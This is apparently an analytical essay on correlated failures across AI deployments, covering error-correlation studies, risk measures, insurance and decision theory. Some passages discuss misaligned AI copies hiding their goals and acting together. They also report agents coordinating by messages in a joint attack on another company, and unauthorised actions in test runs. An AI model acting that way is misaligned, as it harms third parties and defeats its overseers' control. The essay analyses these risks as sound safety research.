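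These values are rough. The automatic judge that labelled the responses missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The corrected ρ could be from about 0.002 to 0.006, depending on whether the spread between models shrinks along with the average. The test also gave small models deliberately difficult prompts. For a large commercial model that fails in 1% of ordinary jobs, a spread of one percentage point between runs would make ρ about 0.01, but nobody has published the repeated runs needed to measure that spread.

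Measurements of ordinary variation between runs can also miss a rare flaw. If 1% of pretraining runs produced a model like the flawed version of Y, a sample of 75 runs would have a 47% chance of including no such model. A small measured ρ is therefore weak evidence that a disaster on Y's scale won't happen.

### Fine-tuning the same model again

Many customers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of two sets of harmless question-and-answer examples, using five random seeds for each combination. They saved the models at several stages and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each saved version fulfilled.

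In the most extreme case, the share of fulfilled requests ranged from 73% to 82% across five seeds. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points and a ρ of about 0.009. This ρ is probably higher than is typical, because it comes from the worst case and includes some randomness in the models' answers.

All of the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the originals, regardless of the random seed, even though the examples contained no safety-related questions. So a thousand customers who separately fine-tune the same model could all weaken its safety training unintentionally. One of the models lost much less of its safety when it was fine-tuned on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content causes most of the loss.

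### Models from different developers

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If their errors are independent, two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are so on only half. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore remove the agreement expected by chance:

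κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum. The study's version of κ treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the models' confidence in each answer. The study found that the mistakes of popular leading models become more alike as the models become more capable.

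They also asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers were correct, without access to the solutions. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A developer who uses one AI model to test another may therefore miss the flaws that the two share.

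For someone who runs a second model as a backup, the worst case is that both models give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often this happens for all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They looked at the cases in which at least one of the two models was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the share expected by chance is

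h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

where h is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, estimated from the other 36 models. This matters because some wrong answers tempt almost every model.

Suppose both models are wrong on 20% of questions and h is 0.5. The expected share is then 5.6%. If the actual share is 20%, the same correction for chance gives a κ of 0.15. The study's average was around 0.14, so shared errors of this size are fairly typical.

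Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models share errors. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file compressor. Texts with similar patterns take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After controlling for character frequency, Tieman and Markou found that pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer errors. Average κ was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in meaning between the answers predicted almost nothing, with κ at 0.141 and 0.139 for the corresponding groups.

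The compression measure is still too weak to rely on for any particular pair of models. Its rank correlation with κ was only −0.216 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, although the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time, according to the summary in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, two wrong models would agree by chance a third of the time.

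### How insurers and traders would see it

Insurers care about shared errors because one cause could lead to many claims at once. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study from the reinsurer Munich Re and an equipment insurer, used nine datasets and two definitions of correlation. One definition compares the errors of two models on the same inputs, much like r. The errors of several methods for predicting house prices were all positively correlated, with correlations above 0.7 between similar methods. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models fine-tuned to classify the mood of financial news than among a set of image classifiers.

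The second definition starts with a base model that many customers fine-tune for different tasks. Li and colleagues swapped the base model and found that error rates on different tasks mostly rose and fell together. Error rates on three sets of texts about mood or market sentiment moved together, while the error rate for sorting news by topic followed them less closely.

This second correlation is closer to what a developer needs, because the base model is a common factor for every task. But it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If one base model made 1% fewer errors than another on every task, the correlation could be perfect even though the choice of base model added very little to the total variance. The correlation may also only show that some base models are better than others at most things. Li and colleagues did not try for high accuracy and used small training sets, so their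 figures may not apply to commercial products.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested seven language models on the same 64 market scenarios. It subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to mispricing, then correlated the rest for all 21 pairs of models. Averaging any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large group of these models would have an effective number of about two.

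A high correlation wasn't always harmful. In simulated markets, language-model traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, as long as their information was accurate or just vague. But when the researchers gave every trader the same commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market with only random traders. The commentary also told the traders to act on a lower estimate, so these errors may come as much from following a shared instruction as from any shared error in reasoning.

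### Does a different provider help?

These studies disagree on how much buying from a second company protects a customer. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the average capability of two models predicted how closely their trades were correlated, and having the same provider made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause. But they summarize Kim and colleagues as attributing shared errors to shared architectures, which suggests that a model with a different design would help.

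The evidence against a provider effect is weak. The researchers list eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven in this test came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out a large effect. The pairs are also far from independent, because each model appears in six of them. Tieman and Markou address this dependence by resampling whole models rather than pairs.

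In Chang and colleagues' study, models from different recipes agreed almost as much as models from separate runs of one recipe, but all the models had the same architecture and safety training. A competitor's model would probably differ in both, and nobody knows how much lower than 0.779 the agreement would then be.

Adding a model from a second provider probably helps somewhat, but the company's name is a poor guide to how much. Tieman and Markou measured differences in the models' answers, and these predicted shared errors at least modestly. Testing two models on the same questions can show how often they fail together. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that mixing them gives less protection than two models that fail independently.

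### Would all copies have the same goals?

The studies so far concern wrong answers and failed refusals. Some AI safety researchers worry that advanced AI systems might share a more serious flaw, pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. They call such systems misaligned, and some of these researchers expect that either nearly all advanced systems will be misaligned or nearly none will.

The argument starts from the high cost of training, which already leads many buyers to share a few models. Developers will fine-tune copies of an advanced system for new tasks instead of training a new one. Organisations that do train competing systems will imitate what has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. And if developers use one generation of systems to help build the next, a misaligned generation could pass on its goals.

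If this is right, the world faces a gamble like model Y. Good systems couldn't keep bad ones in check, because the two would never exist at the same time. Misaligned copies that hid their goals could also wait and act together, so there might be no small failure beforehand to serve as a warning.

Critics accept that developers will use similar methods but doubt that these will produce similar goals. Customers will fine-tune systems for very different tasks, which might change the systems' goals. Defenders reply that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only sets its task and doesn't change its underlying goals. Fraser and colleagues' results are some evidence against this reply, because a little harmless fine-tuning changed how often models fulfilled unsafe requests. Yet the change went in the same direction in every model, as the original argument would lead us to expect.

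Another objection is that identical systems need not cooperate. Two copies that each seek resources for themselves have a reason to fight, even though they have the same kind of goal. Critics also expect warnings that could lead developers to change their methods. For example, a weak system might get caught trying to deceive people, or researchers might demonstrate the problem in a laboratory. Defenders answer that organisations often copy designs with known safety problems.

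The argument is most convincing for exact copies, which start with the same goals as the original model. It is weaker for models trained separately with the same recipe. Chang and colleagues found that such models have noticeably different weaknesses, but those weaknesses were failures to refuse in small models, and goals might vary more or less than these failures do. For systems from different companies, the argument rests mainly on predictions about how companies will behave.

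### Shared flaws and communication in the incidents of 2026

When many AI agents misbehave at once, they may share a flaw, have influenced one another, or both. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one attack on another company's systems in July after exchanging messages.

As with corporate bankruptcies, we can't tell from the total why so many joined. If the agents had been unconnected and each had a 58% chance of attacking, we would expect about 700 attackers. Davis and Lo's formula for contagion also gives about 700 if ten agents began on their own and each had an 8% chance of drawing in any given other agent. The causes may also have combined, if messages spread the idea and similar training made the agents receptive to it.

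Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same agents on the same task without any means of communication. If about 700 still attack, the messages made little difference. If only about ten do, most of the others joined because of what they read. The order of events would also help, since an agent that attacks before receiving any message can't have been following the others.

Failures can also cluster within a single run. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. If the actions had been scattered at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. One unauthorised action may have made the next more likely, or conditions in those ten runs may have triggered a weakness present in every run. Repeating the ten runs from the same starting points would help to distinguish these explanations. If the same runs kept going wrong,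 their conditions would be the likelier cause, and any other copy of the model that met those conditions would also be at risk.

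## Ranking options when the correlation is unknown

The rough estimates of ρ for AI models are mostly 0.01 or less, but they come from small models and leave out rare flaws like Y's. A developer may not get a better estimate by watching a released model closely, because even a very large number of deployments can contain almost no information about ρ.

### Why a thousand deployments can count as one observation

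Suppose a developer releases one model for 1,000 deployments and ten of them fail. The model's own failure rate, Q, is close to 1%. But the developer can't calculate how much Q varies between runs of the same training recipe, because they have seen only one value of it. Deploying this model more would only measure that value more precisely. Ten failures would be equally unsurprising whether every run gave a failure rate of 1% or the rates ranged from 0.1% to 10% and this run happened to land at 1%.

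If a flaw is all-or-nothing, we can work out how many training runs it would take to learn how often it arises. After R runs without the flaw, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaw probabilities above

1 − 0.05^(1/R).

This limit is 95% after one clean run, so the developer has learned almost nothing. It falls to 26% after ten clean runs and to about 4% after 75, the number of pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues compared. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean runs, assuming the developer's tests would detect the flaw.

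Ordinary variation is easier to measure. If Q roughly follows a bell curve across runs, the standard error of its variance estimated from R runs is √(2/(R − 1)) times the true variance, which is 100% for three runs and 20% for 51. Doing 51 runs is feasible for small models but not for one that is very expensive to train.

Some common factors vary within a single release. If a service that every copy relies on has bad weeks, failures will cluster in those weeks, and the developer can estimate this part of ρ from the clusters. A flaw that is in every copy in every week doesn't create such clusters, so the developer can't estimate its contribution this way.

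### Finding the correlation at which the ranking changes

The developer may not need to know ρ, only whether it is above or below the value at which the ranking changes. Let model Z fail in each deployment with probability 1%, like Y, but with an unknown ρ. Model X still fails independently with probability 2%. Under the mean plus one standard deviation, the scores for 1,000 deployments are

X: 20 + 4.4 = 24.4

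Z: 10 + 3.15 × √(1 + 999ρ).

Z's score is 13.1 if ρ is 0 and 109.5 if ρ is 1. The two models tie when ρ is about 0.02, and X is better when ρ is higher.

For other cases, let d be the difference between the two expected totals, σ_X the standard deviation of X's total, and σ₀ the standard deviation that Z's total would have if its failures were independent. With a weight of λ on the standard deviation, the ranking changes at

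ρ = [((d + λσ_X) / (λσ₀))² − 1] / (N − 1).

| Deployments (N) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.049 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Limit for very large N | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |

With a failure rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.02 means that Q has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points between training runs. A single flaw that makes every deployment fail would produce the same ρ if it arose in about one run in 5,000. So the developer can ask whether they are confident that such a flaw is rarer than that. For a new recipe, I doubt that many could say yes.

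Someone willing to assign probabilities to the possible values of ρ needs only their average to calculate Z's overall variance, because Z's expected total is 10 for every ρ and its variance rises linearly with ρ. A developer who sees a 90% chance that the failures are independent and a 10% chance that ρ is 0.2 should therefore act as if ρ were 0.02, the value at which the ranking changes.

The answer depends heavily on the criterion, though. In this comparison, mean-standard-deviation is guaranteed not to choose a dominated option only for weights up to 0.22, and all the weights in the table are higher. At λ = 0.2, which is within the limit, X doesn't overtake Z until ρ reaches 0.30. CVaR has no such limit, but it depends on the form of Q's distribution as well as on ρ. By 95% CVaR, X overtakes Z at a ρ of about 0.004 if Q follows a beta distribution, and at about 0.07 if the correlation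 comes from a single cause that makes every deployment fail. The single cause looks milder by this measure because it is so rare that it makes up only a small part of the worst 5% of cases.

Choosing X results in ten extra failures per 1,000 deployments on average, whatever the value of ρ, because ρ does not affect the mean.

### Assuming the worst dependence

A more cautious developer could assume that the failures depend on each other in the worst possible way. For CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, subadditivity sets the limit:

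CVaR(L₁ + … + L_N) ≤ CVaR(L₁) + … + CVaR(L_N).

The proof uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which combines a threshold with the average excess over it. Each loss has its own best threshold, and the total is compared with the sum of these thresholds. In the total, a loss below its threshold can offset another above its own, which can't happen when each CVaR is calculated separately, so the total's excess is never larger than the sum of the separate excesses. If all losses move together, they exceed their thresholds in the same cases, so there is no offsetting and the CVaR of the total equals the sum of the separate CVaRs.

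A single deployment of Y or Z has a CVaR of 0.2, so 1,000 deployments of either have a CVaR of at most 200, which Y reaches. If Z's failures were independent, 1,000 deployments of Z would have a CVaR of about 17. For X, the figure is about 30, so a developer who assumes that Z also reaches 200 will release X.

But this comparison assumes that X's failures are independent. If the developer doubts that too, X's worst case is a CVaR of 400, because one deployment of X has a CVaR of 0.4. Z is then better on any sensible criterion, since it has a 1% chance of losing everything and X has a 2% chance. Assuming the worst about every option means picking the one with the lowest failure rate. This approach favours X only if there is good evidence that X's failures are independent, and a long record from one training run doesn't provide that evidence.

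Partial knowledge of ρ gives a tighter bound. The 95% CVaR of any distribution can't exceed its mean by more than √19 (about 4.36) standard deviations. If the developer is sure that ρ is at most 0.05, Z's CVaR is at most about 108 rather than 200. But they would have to know that ρ is below about 0.001 to be certain that Z beats X by this measure.

Choosing X for this reason again leads to ten more failures on average than releasing Z. The developer could instead release Z and set money aside for the worst case. That would mean reserving enough for 200 failures, about twelve times as many as if failures were independent, and the reserved money couldn't earn a return elsewhere.

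### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Decision theorists use the term ambiguity for situations where a person lacks a probability they trust. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins, which is inconsistent with assigning any single probability to drawing red from the unknown one.

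Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, adapted this to uncertainty about how two events are related. They told participants only that each of two urns held two balls, each red or black. One ball would come from each urn. Participants chose between betting on the colour from one urn and betting on whether the two balls would match. Suppose someone prefers "red" to "same colour" and "black" to "different colours". The probabilities of red and black add up to 1, and so do those of same and different, so no set of probabilities is consistent with both preferences. The person apparently dislikes not knowing how the urns are related.

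The prize was $25. Epstein and Halevy raised it to $26 for one of the bets to test whether a preference was worth at least a dollar.

| | Choices between two bets (129 people) | Pricing each bet (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred single-urn bets in the pattern above | 19% | 34% |
| Had the opposite pattern | 8% | 24% |
| Avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn | 47% | 41% |

Some people dislike an unknown relation, though fewer than dislike an unknown proportion. The comparison may understate the effect because a single urn is ambiguous too, so the test only detects people who dislike the unknown relation more than the unknown contents of one urn. The opposite pattern was also quite common among those who priced the bets, so it is hard to call aversion to unknown correlation a general human trait.

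If both urns had the same unknown share of red balls, p, the two balls would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Someone unsure only about p should then like the "same colour" bet at least as much as a bet on a fair coin toss. Epstein and Halevy conclude that people who avoid both this bet and Ellsberg's unknown urn must doubt that the two draws follow one shared rate, as well as being unsure what that rate is. A developer may similarly doubt that 1,000 copies share one hidden failure rate, as de Finetti's description assumes, for instance if they suspect that some customers will use the model in ways nobody has thought of.

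A common rule for ambiguity is maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by the least favourable probabilities that the chooser considers possible. We can apply the same idea to the mean plus one standard deviation. If the developer thinks ρ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, Z's score ranges from 13.1 to 41.6. Judging Z by its worst score, 41.6, means choosing X, which scores 24.4. A less pessimistic developer could take a weighted average of Z's best and worst scores, and would choose X if the worst score's weight were above about 40%. Ambiguity about correlation matters only to people who are already averse to risk, because Z's expected total is 10 for every ρ.

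Doubts about the failure rate itself are more serious, since they affect the mean. A capacity can represent such doubts. It assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, as a probability does, but the numbers for an event and its opposite may add up to less than 1. Suppose a cautious developer assigns 0.5% to a failure and 97% to no failure. The remaining 2.5% reflects the developer's lack of confidence, so the failure rate could be anything from 0.5% to 3%.

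Marinacci proved a law of large numbers for such cases in *Limit laws for non-additive probabilities and their frequentist interpretation* (1999). Maccheroni and Marinacci proved it under weaker conditions in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities* (2005). If outcomes are bounded, alike and independent according to the capacity, their average over many repetitions is certain to end up within the interval, here between 0.5% and 3%. The average need not settle on one value, and in some cases it is certain to keep moving forever. If the numbers for opposite events add up to 1, the interval shrinks to a point and the result is the ordinary law of large numbers.

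A million deployments of Z would therefore produce between 5,000 and 30,000 failures, and repetition doesn't narrow the range. X would produce about 20,000. We can't rank the two by their long-run averages because X's failure rate lies inside Z's interval. If the interval ended at 1.5%, Z would have the better long-run average wherever its true rate fell, and the uncertainty wouldn't affect the choice.

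Judging Z by the top of its interval can lead to many avoidable failures. If Z's true rate is 1%, choosing X causes 10,000 extra failures in a million deployments. A developer who judges every new model this way risks extra failures with each release. If the developer's misjudgements are independent across releases, they would largely average out anyway, so the caution has little benefit. It makes more sense if one blind spot could distort all the estimates.

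Investors who distrust their estimates give up returns in a similar way. Epstein and Halevy consider an investor who suspects that stock returns depend on a factor missing from her model. She doesn't know how that factor links the stocks, so she may see little gain from holding many of them. Epstein and Halevy cite a result by Epstein and Seo that such an investor can reasonably stay out of the stock market, even if the number of available stocks is unlimited.

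### What people do in experiments

Repetition makes people more willing to accept ambiguity. In *Ambiguity aversion in the long run*, Liu and Colman (2009) asked students in Taiwan to choose between an urn with a known 50–50 mix of colours and one with an unknown mix. A correct guess of the colour drawn won 500 Taiwan dollars with the first urn and 600 with the second. In another version, the students acted as a chief executive choosing between a marketing programme with a 50% chance of success and one whose chance was between 40% and 80%. They made each choice twice, once for a single case and once for a series, which was 100 draws for the urns and ten countries for the marketing programmes. The second experiment varied the order of the questions and told the students that all possible proportions were equally likely.

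| Share choosing the ambiguous option | Single choice | Repeated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Urns, first experiment (69 students) | 32% | 51% |
| Urns, second experiment (118 students) | 38% | 53% |
| Marketing, first experiment (69 students) | 57% | 71% |
| Marketing, second experiment (125 students) | 38% | 68% |

The payoffs were hypothetical. More importantly for a developer, the computer reset the unknown urn before every draw, so the 100 draws had no common factor. With these resets, and if all proportions are equally likely, the unknown urn has a 96% chance of paying more than the known urn's expected 25,000 dollars. If the computer had kept one proportion for all 100 draws and the player had bet on the same colour throughout, the chance would have been about 58%. The students who switched to the unknown urn had a good reason to, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have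 noticed if a fixed proportion had removed that reason.

Research suggests that many people treat correlated quantities as independent, a tendency called correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave people pairs of investment problems with the same attainable returns but different correlations between the assets. Anyone maximising expected utility should end up with the same returns in both problems. The participants behaved very differently, partly because they ignored the correlations and partly because they tended to split their money evenly.

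An even split can go wrong when the options overlap. An investor who puts half their money in each of two independent funds, A and B, with equal variance has a balanced portfolio. If B is replaced by a fund that holds half A and half B, the same even split leaves the investor with 75% A and 25% B, and the portfolio's variance is 25% higher. A customer who divides work between two suppliers could make the same mistake if one resells the other's model without disclosing it.

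People also neglect correlation when they learn from evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied signals that partly repeat each other, as news reports often do, and found that many people counted the repeated information twice, so their beliefs swung too far. Most participants could in principle do the calculations, but they had trouble noticing the correlation and thinking it through, especially when the problem was complex.

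Double-counting evidence could easily affect a release decision. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and three teams test it with the same set of prompts, which misses the flaw 20% of the time. All three report that the model is clean. If the tests were independent, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 1 in 12,000. But because the teams used the same prompts, they would all miss the flaw together, so the chance only falls to about 1 in 500.

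In a related experiment, people took correlation into account after sampling returns themselves, but ignored it when they only read a description of the probabilities. Developers are usually closer to the second situation, because few see more than a handful of comparable training runs.

### How insurers handle it

Insurers have to put a price on unknown correlation. They use the term accumulation risk for the possibility that one cause leads to losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk for AI agents. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and the contributors include people from insurers, AI developers and research institutes.

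Shared suppliers are one source of accumulation risk. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models for over 80% of business use, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. Court rulings are a less obvious source, since a ruling that widens the liability of companies using AI can raise the expected losses on thousands of policies overnight, even though no system has changed. Many agents interacting could also produce failures that none of them would produce alone.

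Most application developers reduce the risk by keeping a backup from another provider ready, and companies patch AI systems quickly, so a flaw has less time to do damage. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk is low or manageable for now but will probably grow fast. I put little weight on the first part, because a few quiet years in a young market give us very few independent observations of any common factor.

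Most of the exposure is in policies that don't mention AI, but insurers have begun to exclude it. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an American industry body, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own wording. Policies written specifically for AI pay out at most $50 million, a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users will need, and they often exclude failures of the underlying model.

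Limits and exclusions are crude, but both work without an estimate of ρ. An insurer might have 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a full $50 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay more than about $1.05 billion in only one year in a thousand. If every policy has a claim in the same year, it will pay $50 billion. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could just about absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions. Cutting the limit to $5 million per policy reduces the worst case to $5 billion, whatever the correlation. Alternatively, the insurer could exclude failures of the underlying model, which removes the common factor and leaves claims that are closer to independent.

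Customers lose their cover in exactly the cases where a shared flaw hits everyone, and some will put off using AI as a result. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that inadequate insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in economic output over a decade. It adjusted one input to an International Monetary Fund forecast and assumed that the output would change roughly in proportion, so the figure is at best a guess about the order of magnitude.

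Exclusions can also be hard to apply because, without detailed logs from the customer, an insurer may be unable to tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from how the customer set it up. Contracts also have to define when several losses count as one. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should settle this in advance, for example by stating whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

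They want insurers to price accumulation risk instead of avoiding it. Their premium starts from the expected loss, adjusts it for the type of system and the industry, and multiplies the result by a factor for accumulation risk. They don't say how large this factor should be, and admit that uncertainty is greatest here. Model Z gives a sense of the range. An insurer of 1,000 such deployments that wants to collect the expected loss plus one standard deviation must charge 1.3 times the expected loss if ρ is 0, 2.4 times if it is 0.02, and 11 times if it is 1, which hardly anyone would pay.

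To narrow the range, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers track how many of their customers depend on the same models, cloud services and tools. Specialist firms would develop catastrophe scenarios and estimate the losses expected only once in 100 or 250 years, as they already do for cyberattacks. Insurers would also pool their incident records. Money for the most extreme losses would come from other sources, such as a fund run jointly by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and ultimately governments. With these measures, they believe insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030.

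Tracking shared suppliers seems the most useful of these ideas, because an insurer can find out who depends on what before a loss occurs. Pooled records will help less with estimating ρ than their size suggests. If 10,000 claims all involve models from three providers, they provide only a few independent observations of the flaws those models share. The scenarios will therefore rest largely on expert judgement. Trout and colleagues take encouragement from nuclear insurers, who by the 1970s were rating nuclear incidents remarkably accurately with very little loss data, partly because of thorough on-site inspections. But nobody can yet inspect a trained model for hidden flaws the way an inspector can open and examine a valve.

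## Choosing between training runs

A developer can account for chance in training at two points. Before a run, they choose a recipe without knowing which model it will produce. After the run, they can test the model and decide whether to release it or train another. By then the model either has a flaw or doesn't, but the developer doesn't know whether the tests would have found one.

### The risk of a recipe

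Before training, a deployment can go badly because the run produces a bad model or because a good model has bad luck. CVaR can combine these two risks in at least three ways. If L is the loss in one deployment and M is the model that the run produces, they are

average per-run CVaR = E[CVaR(L | M)]

single-use CVaR = CVaR(L)

fleet CVaR = CVaR(E[L | M]).

For the average per-run CVaR, we calculate each possible model's CVaR separately and average the results over runs. The single-use CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of all combinations of model and outcome. For the fleet CVaR, we replace each model's outcomes with their average, as if the model had a huge number of deployments, and then average over the worst 5% of runs.

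The table compares the recipes behind models X and Y with a third, W. Every run of recipe X produces a model that fails 2% of the time, while recipe Y has a 1% chance of producing a model with a flaw in every copy. Recipe W is equally likely to produce a model that fails 1% of the time or one that fails 3% of the time.

| 95% level | Recipe X | Recipe Y | Recipe W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per-run CVaR | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
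| Single-use CVaR | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fleet CVaR | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Y looks 40 times as safe as X by the average per-run CVaR, twice as safe by the single-use CVaR, and ten times as dangerous by the fleet CVaR. X and W differ only in the fleet CVaR. When a loss is either 0 or 1, the single-use CVaR depends only on the overall probability of failure, so correlation between deployments doesn't affect it.

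The fleet CVaR suits a developer who will train one model and use it everywhere. It assumes a fleet so large that independent luck cancels out, so it slightly understates X's risk at 1,000 deployments. The single-use CVaR suits a customer who will run one copy and doesn't know how its training went. The average per-run CVaR suits, for example, an insurer that covers many separately trained models, knows what each one is like, and holds a separate reserve for each. With Y, this insurer would reserve the full loss for the rare flawed model and nothing for the others. Since nobody can reliably spot such a flaw, the average per-run CVaR makes Y look much safer than it is.

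### Extra risk without a bad decision

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) is about the gap between the single-use and the average per-run CVaR for methods that learn a decision from data. One example is a retailer that sets its order for each product from last year's sales. If last year was unusually slow, those data lead the retailer to order little, and an ordinary week's demand then empties the shelves.

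Besbes and Rieger compare such a method with an oracle that knows the true probabilities and picks the action with the lowest CVaR. The method's regret is the amount by which its single-use CVaR exceeds the oracle's CVaR, and it has two parts:

regret = (average per-run CVaR − oracle's CVaR) + (single-use CVaR − average per-run CVaR).

The first bracket is how much we lose by choosing worse actions than the oracle. Besbes and Rieger call the second bracket the sample-risk premium. This premium would be zero if we used expected losses instead of CVaR, because an average of averages is the overall average.

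The premium can't be negative because, in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the average per-run CVaR can use a different threshold for each action, while the single-use CVaR must use the same threshold for all of them. The premium is zero only if a single threshold is best for practically every action the method might choose. Recipe W meets this condition because a threshold of 0 is best for both of its possible models.

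In one example, every action the method chooses is optimal, but the premium is still positive. One action always loses 1, and the other is a gamble that loses 2 with probability 25% and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a CVaR of 1 when averaging over the worst half of cases, so the oracle could choose either. The method uses one past result of the gamble. If that result was a loss of 2, the method picks the certain loss, and otherwise it picks the gamble.

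It therefore picks the certain loss a quarter of the time. Overall, it loses 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and nothing with probability 9/16. The worst half of cases consists of all the losses and 1/16 with no loss, which gives

single-use CVaR = (2 × 3/16 + 1 × 4/16) / (1/2) = 1.25.

Always picking the same action would have given 1, whichever action it was. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from choosing between two equally good actions based on chance variation in the data.

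The fleet CVaR in this example is only 0.75, because the worst half of runs is split equally between the certain loss, which averages 1, and the gamble, which averages 0.5. Someone with a large fleet would prefer the gamble and always take it, for an average loss of 0.5.

Besbes and Rieger also calculated the premium's share of the regret for a method that picks the action that would have had the lowest CVaR on past data. The share was between about 74% and 97% in their examples. In one example, a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The premium made up 76% of the regret with 110 past observations and 97% with 6,430.

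Both parts shrink as data accumulate, but the premium shrinks more slowly, so its share rises. With perfect knowledge, the seller would make an average profit of 0.0125 in the worst tenth of cases. By the single-use CVaR, the learned order makes about 0.0027 with 110 observations and 0.0111 with 6,430. The examples have losses of many sizes. If a loss can only be 0 or 1 and every possible model fails less than 5% of the time, the premium at the 95% level is zero.

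These shares don't carry over to a developer who trains once. The premium shows up in pooled losses only if each deployment learns from its own fresh data, as with a retailer that has thousands of products. Besbes and Rieger note that if all deployments use one trained model, the pooled losses reveal only that model's CVaR.

### Learning methods that depend less on luck

A government that runs one experiment and then applies the result to a whole population is in much the same position as a developer with one training run. Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, ask how it should choose the method that will turn the experiment into a policy, such as a rule for who gets a job-training course. Let B be the average benefit of the learned policy across the population, and B* that of the best possible policy. They score a method by

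risk-aware regret = B* − E[B] + λ × Var(B),

where a lower score is better and λ is the price of risk. The variance is taken over possible experiments, so differences between people within the population carry no penalty. This is the mean-variance counterpart of the fleet CVaR. Suppose one method always achieves an average benefit of 10, while another averages 11 with a standard deviation of 5. With λ = 0.1, the second method's variance costs it 2.5, so the steadier one wins.

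Barnhard and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion can violate first-order dominance, a defect that mean-variance has wherever it is used. They defend the criterion as an approximation to expected utility when the variation between experiments is small. That defense does not cover a rare flaw shared by every copy of a model, because the variation it causes is not small.

Their main result is about stability. If replacing one of the n people in the experiment can never change B by more than β, then

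Var(B) ≤ nβ²/4.

In an experiment with 10,000 people, a β of 0.002 keeps the standard deviation of B at or below 0.1. The bound holds however complicated the method is.

To get stability, Barnhard and colleagues propose learning a separate policy from each of many random subsamples of the experiment. Each policy votes on whether to treat a given person, and the share of votes in favour becomes that person's probability of treatment. If the experiment has n people and each subsample has m, replacing one person affects only a fraction m/n of the votes. The average benefit is the same as that of a policy learned from a single random subsample, and the variance is no larger and usually smaller. But if the subsamples are too small, each policy is learned from too little data. They find that subsampling is most worthwhile in small experiments where accuracy improves slowly with more data.

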